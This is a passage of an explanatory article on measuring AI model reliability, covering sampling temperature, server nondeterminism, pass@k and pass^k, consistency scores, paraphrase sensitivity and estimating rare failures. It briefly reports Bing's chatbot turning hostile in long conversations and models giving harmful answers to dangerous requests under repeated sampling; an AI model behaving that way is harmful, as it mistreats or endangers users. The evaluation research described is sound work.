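# Measuring how reliable AI model outputs are: inconsistency, contradiction and performance on unusual inputs

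## What reliability means, and what accuracy leaves out

The reliability of an AI model is how dependably it performs when someone repeats a request, rewords it, or changes the conditions in which the model works. Accuracy, the share of test questions that a model gets right, is a different property, and a model can score high on one and low on the other. A customer-service model might answer 90% of a test's questions correctly and still approve a refund on Monday that it refuses on Tuesday, for the same customer under the same policy. Reliability in this sense concerns natural variation and accidental faults. Deliberate attacks, in which someone crafts an input to make a model misbehave, belong to a separate field of research.

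### How a language model produces an answer

A large language model is a program that continues text. The text it receives, including the user's question and any instructions, is called the prompt. The model splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities from the longer text. This repeats until the answer is complete. One complete attempt at a question or task is called a run.

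A model usually picks the next word partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. An online tutorial, *Temperature*, gives the example "The cat sat on the", with six candidates for the next word. At a temperature of 0.8, "mat" has a probability of 52%, "floor" 25%, "couch" 13%, "table" 6%, "bed" 3% and "chair" 2%. So about half the runs at this setting would pick a word other than "mat".

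Under the standard formula, halving the temperature squares each probability, and the software then rescales the results to add up to one. "Mat" rises to about 76% and "floor" drops to 18%. Doubling the temperature to 1.6 takes square roots instead, so "mat" falls to 34% and "chair" rises from 2% to nearly 7%. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token.

Each token a model chooses becomes part of the input for the next step, so one different word early in an answer can change its conclusion. Setting the temperature to zero removes a major source of this variation. However, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that small differences in how servers carry out arithmetic, for instance when many users share a machine, can still change the output. They also note that reasoning models, which work through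 intermediate steps before they answer, do not let users set the temperature.

### What an average hides

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a method of scoring, which lets researchers compare models. The usual score is accuracy. Give each question a value y of 1 if the model gets it right and 0 if it does not. For N questions,

accuracy = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_N) / N.

A model that gets 170 of 200 questions right has an accuracy of 170/200, or 85%. Most benchmarks take one run per question.

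Accuracy is easy to compute and understand, and it is the right measure for somebody who only wants to know how often a model succeeds. But very different models can have the same accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues contrast two agents (models that act over many steps with tools such as a browser or a database), both with 60% accuracy. Suppose each attempts ten tasks five times and succeeds on 30 of the 50 runs. One agent succeeds on every run of six tasks and fails on every run of the other four, while the other agent succeeds on three of the five runs of every task.

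A company could give the first agent the six tasks it does well and keep the other four for its staff. It couldn't divide the work this way with the second agent, which has a 60% chance of success on every task. The chance that the second agent succeeds twice in a row on the same task is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. A benchmark that runs each task once would give both agents a score of about six out of ten.

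Gains and losses can also cancel out. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that rewording questions typically moved average accuracy by no more than 5%, though individual answers changed far more. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and rewording them turns ten right answers wrong and eight wrong answers right. Accuracy falls only from 80% to 78%, even though 18 answers have switched between right and wrong.

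Accuracy also doesn't measure how severe a failure is. Two file-management agents that each complete 80% of their tasks would get the same score, even if one fails by putting files in the wrong subfolder and the other by permanently deleting documents from a shared drive.

### Reliability in aviation and nuclear engineering

Safety engineers faced these problems long before language models existed. Their textbooks define reliability as the probability that a system will do its job without failing for a set length of time under stated conditions. Regulators also require the worst failures to be the rarest, a requirement that no success rate can express.

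The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Risk Assessment in Regulation* describes risk as a combination of how likely an accident is and how much harm it does, using unicycling and skydiving as examples. Unicyclists fall often but usually land on their feet, while a skydiver's parachute seldom fails to open but can kill when it does. Counting only the failures would make unicycling look more dangerous than skydiving.

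*System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large aeroplanes, quantifies this idea. It sorts failures by severity and sets a maximum probability for each class.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
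| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | About 1 in a billion |

These ceilings are also averages over flight hours, but each class of harm has its own. A rate of one failure per million flight hours is well within the ceiling for major failures but a thousand times too high for catastrophic ones.

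Besides the numbers, the FAA tells designers to assume that any single component may fail during any flight, however improbable the failure, and to make sure that no such failure is catastrophic. Equipment must also work across the aeroplane's full normal operating envelope and in any weather that can reasonably be expected, including turbulence and lightning.

Nuclear rules follow a similar logic. The design criteria in US federal regulations (eCFR) cover a reactor's protection system, which senses accident conditions and triggers the safety systems. No single failure may disable its protective function. If it loses power or is exposed to extreme heat or fire, it must fail into a safe state or another state that its designers have shown to be acceptable. These requirements reflect a principle that the NRC's *Defense in depth* defines as several independent layers of protection, so that safety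 never depends on one layer alone, however robust.

Rabanser and colleagues compared practice in these and other industries, including cars and process control, and found four recurring concerns. Engineers want behaviour to be repeatable, so that the same conditions produce the same response. They want graceful degradation, with performance declining gradually under stress instead of collapsing. They want failure to be predictable, so that people know where to expect it and the system can hand over or shut down when its uncertainty is high. They also want harm to be bounded, so that even a bad failure stays within acceptable limits.

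The textbook definition does not carry over easily to AI agents. It depends on an agreed notion of failure, a known pattern of demands and a stated set of operating conditions, and Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents lack all three. An agent can reach the correct result by unsafe steps, which may or may not count as a failure. It can encounter any web page or instruction, and the software and data around it keep changing, so there is no fixed stream of demands over which to calculate a failure rate like the FAA's. Researchers therefore measure narrower behaviours one at a time, such as how often repeated runs agree, and treat these as working measures of reliability.

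Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that was always right would also be perfectly consistent, but they argue that current models are well short of that limit. They found that two years of large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. In the companion article *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that agents working alone in high-stakes settings would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stopped being a separate concern. That range is a judgement, not a measurement, but the number of requests an agent handles helps explain why it is so high. An agent that handles 10,000 requests a day fails 100 times a day at 99% accuracy and about once every ten days at 99.999%.

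### Right, consistent, robust, and aware of doubt

In everyday speech, "reliable" can mean several things that researchers have to measure separately. Suppose a traveller asks a model when the last train home leaves, and the correct time is 23:05.

- **Being right** means answering 23:05.
- **Being consistent** means giving the same answer, whatever it is, each time the traveller asks.
- **Being robust** means still getting to 23:05 when the traveller types "last train home tonite??".
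- **Knowing when one may be wrong** means that stated confidence tracks success. If the model attaches 90% confidence to many such answers, about nine in ten of them should be correct. Researchers call this agreement calibration.

Suppose a model learned last year's train timetable, in which the last train left at 23:40, but the last train now leaves earlier. The model may answer 23:40 in all of a hundred runs, however the question is worded. It would then be perfectly consistent on this question with zero accuracy. A traveller who asks again to make sure would take the repeated answer as confirmation and miss the train. Lowering the temperature would not help, because it only makes the most probable answer more frequent, and here that answer is wrong.

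*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) tested how language models communicate risk in ordinary words. For likelihood, all but three of the models had average consistency scores above 0.8, where 1.0 is perfect, but their calibration was poor. Raising the temperature improved calibration slightly but reduced consistency considerably.

Calibration can mislead too. A model that gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is well calibrated on average, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. For that, confidence has to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, argue that calibration, broadly understood, should become a primary target when developers evaluate and train models. They think the stakes are highest for agents, where one misjudged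 decision can affect every later step of a task.

Consistency is desirable only when a question calls for the same or compatible answers. A question about a refund policy does, but a model asked for ten birthday party ideas would be little help with brainstorming if it gave the same ten every time.

People who use AI worry about unreliability, although they seldom split it up this way. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic invited users of its Claude models to be interviewed by Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. According to *What 81,000 people want from AI*, the study led by Saffron Huang that Anthropic published in March 2026, unreliability was the most common concern. It was raised by 26.7% of respondents, ahead of jobs and the economy (22.3%) and loss of human autonomy (21.9%). Respondents could name several concerns and named 2.3 on average, so those who raised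 unreliability did not necessarily consider it their main concern.

In a separate count, 37% of interviewees described unreliability as an obstacle to good decisions, and 79% of that group had experienced it themselves. One researcher in the United States recalled a series of answers that were "internally consistent, confident, and wrong in subtle but compounding ways."

Everyone in the sample already used Claude, so the public at large might rank its worries differently. The category is also broad, covering invented facts, fake citations and the work of checking, and most of that concerns accuracy. The survey is good evidence that users care about dependable answers, but it doesn't show how much of their trouble comes from inconsistency or unusual inputs.

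### Edge conditions

An edge condition is a legitimate input or setting that is very different from what benchmarks or ordinary use usually contain. Some edge conditions involve wording, including dialect, slang and typing errors. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a travel agent program that books the right flight when a user asks to leave on "Friday morning", but searches for the wrong date when a colleague writes "Friday AM".

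The form of an input can also change while its content stays the same. A date might switch from 2025-01-15 to Jan 15, 2025. A flight database might list departure, arrival, price and carrier in that order on Monday and, after an update, in a different order on Tuesday. A program that relies on a field's position rather than its meaning will then read the wrong value, possibly without any sign of trouble.

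Models can also become less reliable as inputs or conversations get longer. A model that handles a one-page contract well may make mistakes on a three-hundred-page one, and a conversation can go wrong after many turns even though each message is ordinary. When Microsoft previewed its Bing chatbot in 2023, users found that it could turn argumentative or hostile during long conversations, so the company limited their length.

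Finally, the tools and sources an agent relies on may fail. A search tool might return an error message, or a web page might not load. A robust agent tries again, looks for another source, and reports that one source was unavailable. A brittle one may treat the error as "no results found" or make up the content it couldn't retrieve.

An input that is unusual in a benchmark can be common in use, because the people who built the benchmark cleaned up the questions or supplied tools that never break. Suppose a model gets 90% of cleanly typed questions right but only 45% of those with typing errors. If 2% of a benchmark's questions contain such errors, the model scores 0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 45%, or about 89%, and the weakness barely affects the score. If 30% of customers' messages contain them, the same model's accuracy in use is 0.70 × 90% + 0.30 × 45%, or 76.5%.

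## Different answers to the same question

A model can give an unexpected answer even when the input is ordinary. It may answer the same prompt differently the second time, partly because it chooses tokens at random and partly because of the computers that run it.

### Why identical prompts diverge

Sampling is the well-known cause of different answers, and a small chance of variation at each token adds up over a long answer. Suppose the most probable token has a probability of 99% at every step of a 100-token answer. The chance of drawing it every time is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so nearly two runs in three would differ from that text somewhere. Many of these differences only affect the wording, but some change a number or a verdict.

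Setting the temperature to zero rules out sampling, but some variation remains. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article for the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He traced this variation to the way computers add numbers.

Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. A computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips work in binary, but rounding has the same effect. Thinking Machines demonstrated this with eight numbers whose true sum is zero. Shuffling and adding them 10,000 times produced 102 different totals.

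Producing text with a language model normally involves no race between the many small processors on a graphics chip, where the result would depend on which one finishes first. Such races are often blamed for the order changing from one run to the next. But when Thinking Machines repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip, the results were identical to the last bit.

The main cause of these differences is batching. A server processes several users' requests together to make better use of the chip, and the batch size varies with traffic. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with requests that each require the sum of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If a request arrives alone, one processor computes a + b, another computes c + d, and the chip adds the two results. If four requests arrive together, the processors are busy enough without splitting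 any request, so one processor handles each request and adds a, b, c and d in sequence. The two totals can differ in their last digits. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

Such a difference usually has no effect, because one candidate token is much more probable than the others. It matters when two tokens are almost equally probable. If one has a probability of 41.0001% and another 41.0000%, a rounding difference can reverse their order, and software set to temperature zero will then pick the second token instead of the first. The model then generates the rest of its answer from a different text.

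In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) sent 350 requests to Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, then again under a steady load of traffic. The two outputs for each request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference. After that, most pairs diverged almost immediately.

The best-known demonstration is also from Thinking Machines, which gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The runs produced 80 distinct texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they diverged: 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

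Queens is part of New York City, so both versions are right. The experiment used one prompt and one model, and it counted distinct texts, a much stricter test than counting distinct answers. It shows that temperature zero does not guarantee repeatable output, but it does not measure how often the substance changes. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier tests of hosted models in which runs that were supposed to be deterministic produced gaps of up to 70% between the best and worst task scores.

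### The price of repeatable output

Thinking Machines proposed rewriting the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the chip, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 outputs about Feynman were identical. The new kernels were slower, however. A single chip running a smaller model took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short texts with the normal software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

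Two popular programs for serving models, vLLM and SGLang, soon offered deterministic modes built on this idea. These modes slow down responses for everyone who shares the server. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a server handling eleven requests produced 931 tokens a second in normal mode, but only about 415 when one of them needed a repeatable answer. Their alternative, LLM-42, generates tokens at full speed, then recomputes recent ones in fixed-size blocks and goes back to the last matching token if the two versions differ. More than half of the requests needed no correction.

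CoRun keeps the fast kernels and controls the batches instead. It processes each prompt by itself, then pads every batch with dummy entries so that the batch size stays constant while the model generates text. Zhao and colleagues measured 15% to 324% more output per second than with batch-invariant kernels.

Besides varying the batch size, servers cut long prompts into pieces and reuse calculations stored from earlier requests. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang under these conditions, using two configurations of each. Three of the four configurations passed every test with Llama 3.1 8B. With Gemma 3 4B, another small model, all four showed mismatches in every kind of test, and in one configuration only 193 of 296 comparisons between batch sizes matched exactly.

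These tests compare the raw scores behind each token bit by bit, so a mismatch may leave the text unchanged. Vosti has a machine-checked proof that the server's scheduling cannot alter the scores. Its scores matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but it is slower than the other two programs in their normal modes.

Such guarantees hold only for a fixed model, chip and software version. In January 2026, Gond and colleagues observed that operators used deterministic modes mostly for debugging and verification, so most users of hosted models should still expect some variation.

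Repeatable output can also make a model look more consistent than it is. If two answers are almost equally likely, a deterministic server returns the slightly more likely one every time. To measure how likely a model is to give each answer, an evaluator has to leave sampling on and run the question many times.

### One success or every success

One way to summarise repeated runs is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used it to test Codex, an early programming model from OpenAI, and credited the score to a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues. Pass@k suits programming because automatic tests can find a working program among failed ones. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with a hundred.

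Customer service offers no such second chance. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, therefore proposed pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed.

Evaluators estimate both scores from the same data. Suppose they run a task n times and count c successes, and let C(n, k) stand for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Then, for that task,

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

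pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

and the benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. The formula for pass^k gives the share of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. With four successes in five runs and k = 2, there are ten possible pairs, and six of them contain two successes, so pass^2 is 0.6. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 1.

Squaring the success rate instead would give 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, but this estimate is biased. Chen and colleagues show that this kind of shortcut is biased for pass@k, and a small example shows the same for pass^k. If a task with a true success rate of 50%, and so a true pass^2 of 0.25, is run twice, the observed success rate is 0 a quarter of the time, 0.5 half of the time and 1 a quarter of the time. Squaring the observed rate gives 0.375 on average, which is too high. The proper formula gives 0, 0 and 1 in those three cases,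 which average exactly 0.25 when weighted by how often each occurs.

Comparing two systems that are both 90% accurate shows what the scores add to accuracy. System A solves the same 90 of 100 tasks on every run. System B has a 90% chance of solving each task on each run, independent of its other runs.

| Score | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| pass^2 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
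| pass^4 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| pass^8 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| pass@8 | 0.90 | almost 1 |

System B looks far better on pass@8 and far worse on pass^8, so reporting only one of these measures can favour either system. Real systems fall somewhere between the two. In the original τ-bench tests, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of retail tasks and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If every task had had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so GPT-4o must have been much more likely to succeed on some tasks than on others. Newer models still show a gap between pass@k and pass^k. On *E-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in everyday software products, GPT-5.5 had a pass@3 of 82.97% and a pass^3 of 57.59%.

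The choice of score also affects how developers tune a model. For one version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for a single attempt and 0.8 was best for pass@100, where more varied outputs help because only one attempt has to succeed.

### Scoring consistency by itself

A model that fails every time has a pass^k of zero, although it is perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues wanted a score that separates consistency from ability. For each task they take the observed success rate p and compute

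outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

and then average over tasks. The score is 1 if all runs succeed or all runs fail, and 0 if they split evenly. System A scores 1. System B, given enough runs, scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)², or 0.64.

The preprint of their paper used a different formula, which was wrong. On the project's website, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team credits four readers who noticed the error independently. The original formula divided the sample variance of the runs by p(1 − p), the largest variance possible at success rate p, and subtracted the result from 1. Sample variance, which statisticians use to estimate the variance of a wider population from a small sample, divides by n − 1 instead of n.

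For four successes in five runs, the variance in the numerator is 0.20 and the denominator is 0.16. The score is 1 − 0.20/0.16, or −0.25, which the software raised to 0. The software also raised the score to 0 for every other task with mixed results, so four successes in five received the same consistency score as three in five.

The corrected version divides the observed variance, 0.16, by 0.25, the largest variance any success rate can produce. The score is then 1 − 0.16/0.25 = 0.36, which equals (2 × 0.8 − 1)². Both changes were necessary. With the old denominator, the ratio would have been 1 for every mixed task, and the score would still have been 0.

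The corrected score tends to be too high when there are few runs. A task that succeeds at random half the time should score 0. If it is run five times, the results split 3–2 in 20 of the 32 equally likely sequences, for a score of 0.04. They split 4–1 in ten, for a score of 0.36, and all five agree in two, for a score of 1. The average score is therefore 0.2. In general, the expected score over n runs is too high by 4p(1 − p)/n, where p is now the true success rate, so with 25 runs the same task would average 0.04.

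This is harmless if the aim is to describe the runs at hand, which is Princeton's justification for the formula. But a score from five runs can't be compared with one from 25, and a low score from five runs is close to what coin tosses would produce.

### Agreement when there is no answer key

Outcome consistency records only success and failure, so an agent that fails in five different ways still scores 1. Many questions also have no answer key. In such cases researchers can measure how far the answers themselves agree, and a common statistic for this is Krippendorff's alpha, which originally served to compare human judges:

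alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

The observed figure comes from pairs of answers to the same question, and the expected figure comes from pairs drawn at random from all the answers. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, while 0 means that two answers to the same question agree no more often than two drawn at random from all the answers.

Suppose a model answers four yes-or-no questions twice each, with the results yes–yes, yes–yes, no–no and yes–no. One of the four pairs differs, so observed disagreement is 0.25. The eight answers contain five yeses and three noes, and 15 of the 28 ways to pair them give different answers, so the disagreement expected by chance is about 0.54. Krippendorff's alpha is therefore 1 − 0.25/0.54, or about 0.53, even though 75% of the pairs agree. For ranked answers, such as "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", an ordinal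 version counts a wide gap as more disagreement than a narrow one.

Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, used the ordinal version on three recent models. For each of 340 respondents to the 2022 US General Social Survey, they gave each model the person's age, sex, education, income, religion and party, and asked it to predict the person's answers to two questions about vaccines. Each model received every profile ten times, at a temperature of 0.2.

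| Model | Alpha, "vaccines are safe" | Alpha, confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.970 | 0.976 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.972 | 0.984 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.600 | 0.769 |

GPT-5.4-mini placed everybody in one of two categories on the first question, with 68% in "strongly agree" and 32% in "agree". With so little spread, two random answers would agree more than half the time by chance, so each disagreement lowers alpha a lot. If single runs followed the same split, an alpha of 0.600 means that about 17% of pairs disagreed, not that 40% of answers changed. GPT-5.4-mini was still much less steady than the other two models.

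The two steadier models were not especially accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34% of respondents would disagree that vaccines are safe, but only 4% did. Gemini 3 Flash's average prediction was close to the true average, but it put 63% of respondents in a single category. All three models almost never predicted the neutral answer, which 26% of respondents chose. In four of six comparisons, the models' predictions agreed with the real answers less well than those of a simple statistical model using the same six facts.

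The conditions favoured consistency, since each answer was a single number and the temperature was low. Agreement within one batch of runs is also weak evidence of agreement over time. When Huang and Lee repeated the basic prompt one to two months later under the same model names, the distribution of answers about vaccine safety had shifted for GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They could not tell whether the providers had updated the models or the shift was ordinary variation between runs.

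### How many runs a claim needs

All these scores are estimates, and they are more uncertain when based on few runs. For n independent trials with a success rate p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the measured rate, and intervals built this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right has a standard error of 3 percentage points and an interval of roughly 84% to 96%. With 900 right out of 1,000, the interval narrows to about 88% to 92%.

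Asking 100 questions ten times each also yields 1,000 results, but they are not 1,000 independent questions. For System A, the last nine rounds merely repeat the first, and the interval for questions of this kind stays at 84% to 96%. For System B every run is a fresh draw, so the interval does narrow to 88% to 92%. Between these extremes, with N questions and r runs of each,

(standard error)² = (variance between questions) / N + (variance within questions) / (N × r).

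Extra runs reduce only the second term. If the total variance of 0.09 is split equally between the two terms, ten runs of 100 questions give a standard error of about 2.2 points. Asking about 180 different questions once each would give the same standard error with less than a fifth as many answers. Repeated runs do measure the score on those 100 questions more precisely, but few people care only about those questions.

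The variance between questions can be large, because failures cluster. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school mathematics problems by changing names and numbers. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the model gpt-oss-20b's failures came from versions that contained the fraction 2/7. Two other models' failures clustered in a similar way on other problems. A test set without 2/7 would miss most of the juggling failures, however often evaluators ran it.

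Rare failures are even harder to measure, because a test may not produce any. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without a failure, a failure rate of up to 0.3% remains plausible.

A company that wants to claim at most one failure in 10,000 therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. Running only 10,000 is not enough, because a model that fails once in 10,000 trials on average would have a 37% chance of passing. If one failure occurs, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n for n trials, so the company needs about 47,000 trials. Estimating the failure rate, rather than just its upper limit, takes many more. Under the approximation Kim and colleagues use, a standard error of one in 100,000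 around a rate of one in 10,000 requires a million trials.

The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. Running 100 prompts 300 times each produces 30,000 trials. But if the model fails only on a kind of request that makes up one in 10,000, there is a 99% chance that none of the 100 prompts is of that kind.

A failure rate of "one in 10,000" also means little unless its unit is stated. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) distinguishes the probability that a task or conversation fails, the rate of an event per response or hour, and the expected severity of the harm. A model that fails in one response out of 10,000 fails in about one conversation out of 1,000 if conversations have ten responses each and the failures are independent.

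### Estimating failures too rare to count

A developer can partly predict how a model will behave after release by testing it on a large number of conversations. For *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and had a newer model write new replies. OpenAI used these replies to estimate how often 20 kinds of undesired behaviour would occur, then compared the estimates with the rates after release. Across several models and about 1.3 million conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be estimated as 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big. Even at this scale, OpenAI does not expect to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

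Because failures cluster in certain types of question, a test that focuses on those types can measure the failure rate with fewer runs. Kim and colleagues start with ordinary test questions, note which ones the model gets wrong, and then draw more questions of that type. This inflates the number of failures, so they correct for it afterwards. If a type of question makes up 1% of the original mix but 50% of the test, each failure on it counts for one-fiftieth. In the best case, this method reached the same precision with 156 times fewer runs. Two models that were both more than 99.9% accurate had failure rates of 0.0254% and 0.0614%, a 2.4-fold difference. The method requires questions with known answers and parts that a program can vary, so it suits school mathematics better than open conversation.

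In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use only a model's replies to estimate how often it produces runaway outputs, such as extremely long ones. They calculate the probability in stages. If one prompt in ten produces a long reply, one in ten of those produces a very long one, and three in ten of those pass the final threshold, the overall probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. The method produced estimates from as few as 200 replies, and the authors applied it to models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Because a program assembles the prompts from tokens according to a mathematical procedure, they offer the results as a way to compare models, not as failure rates in real use.

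Another approach is to extrapolate from failures that almost happened. A prompt that gets an acceptable reply today may still have a small chance of getting a bad one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this chance for each prompt in a test set and look at how the highest values grow as the set gets larger.

Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a 10⁻⁴ chance of a bad reply, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 10⁻³ chance. The exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, so it has been multiplied by 0.75. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase in prompts multiplies it by 0.75 again, giving 2.25 for 10,000 prompts and about 1.7 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts would then have about a one in 50 (10⁻¹·⁷) chance of a bad reply, even though no prompt in the test set came near that. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend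 to the ten riskiest prompts.

One test of the forecasts used requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is accurate enough to help decide whether a problem deserves attention, but much too coarse to certify a rate of one in 10,000. With only ten data points, the result depends on which prompts happen to be in the test set. The method also assumes that real users send the same kinds of prompts as the testers.

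In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of samples needed to estimate how often a model misbehaves. They alter the model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, sample from the altered model, and weight each reply by how likely the original model was to write it. About 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000 for a single prompt. The method requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models.

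Angell and colleagues also found that a single run can miss most of the requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. With temperature zero and one reply to each of 313 harmful requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 sampled replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. Rewording the requests, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Even a precise failure rate for one prompt may therefore be a poor estimate of the rate for the same request in different words.

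## How rewording a question changes the answer

People rarely ask for the same thing in the same words. If a rewording keeps the meaning of a question, a reliable model should keep its answer, a requirement that researchers call invariance under paraphrase. Write f(x) for the model's answer to a question x, and T for any rewording that preserves meaning. The requirement is then

f(T(x)) = f(x),

where two answers count as equal if they have the same content. "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Which city serves as Australia's capital?" should both produce Canberra, or at least the same wrong city.

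### Early tests and the trouble with formatting

This idea predates chatbots. *Same Question, Different Answers* recounts that Gan and Ng reworded the questions of a reading test in 2019 and found that accuracy dropped substantially. In 2020, Ribeiro and colleagues made invariance a formal test for language software, checking whether the output stays the same after changes to the input that should not affect it. Elazar and colleagues then showed that the language models of the time often gave inconsistent answers to paraphrased factual questions.

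Prompt layout also affected accuracy. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) varied details such as capitalisation, separators and the numbering of options, and accuracy on the same task could change by up to 76 percentage points. Capitalisation made a large difference on some tasks, but it did not reliably predict which format would do better. A user could not improve a format step by step either, because a change that raised accuracy was often followed by one that lowered it.

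Part of this swing came from the scoring. Older evaluations often compared the probabilities a model gave each answer option, or searched its reply for an exact string, so a right answer in an unexpected form could count as wrong. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. Under probability scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on a science test ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged its answers instead, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

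In the study by Hua and colleagues, better scoring made average results steadier across prompt templates, but many individual answers still depended on the template. Annotators graded answers to 300 questions under all 12 templates, and on 27% of the questions the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the figure was 48%. These results only partly support the paper's conclusion that prompt sensitivity may be more an artefact of evaluation than a flaw in the models.

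### Building a set of equivalent questions

*Same Question, Different Answers*, a July 2026 study from the University of Maryland, measured this contrast on a larger scale. It tested 13 models, four from OpenAI and nine open models from the Llama and Qwen families, on questions from four benchmarks: SimpleQA (1,129 short factual questions), TruthfulQA (511 questions that invite common misconceptions), GSM8K (989 school mathematics problems) and MATH-500 (152 harder mathematics problems).

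GPT-4.1 Mini wrote the paraphrases. Each request included a randomly chosen tip, such as reordering the clauses or using safe synonyms, or specified a tone such as formal, casual or polite. Software discarded any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. GPT-4.1 Mini then judged whether the two versions called for exactly the same information, and a smaller model checked that each implied the other. On GSM8K, an average of 8.4 paraphrases per question remained.

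Five people checked about 1,250 pairs by hand. They agreed with the automatic verdict on 98.0% of pairs from TruthfulQA, 96.9% from SimpleQA, 94.6% from MATH-500 and 92.4% from GSM8K.

The models answered every version with random sampling turned off. For the mathematics problems, the researchers converted equivalent answers such as 0.25 and 1/4 to a common form before comparing them. For the factual questions, four language models labelled each reply right, wrong or not attempted, and a label counted only if at least three agreed.

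### The measures, worked on five questions

Suppose a model answers five questions, each in its original wording and in three paraphrases.

| Question | Original | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 | Majority of paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | right | right |
| B | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |
| C | wrong | right | right | wrong | right |
| D | right | right | wrong | right | right |
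| E | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

The study's main measures give these results:

| Measure | What it counts | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | Right answers to the original wording | 3/5 = 60% |
| Average accuracy | Right answers across all paraphrases | 8/15 = 53% |
| Majority-vote accuracy | Questions whose most common answer is right | 3/5 = 60% |
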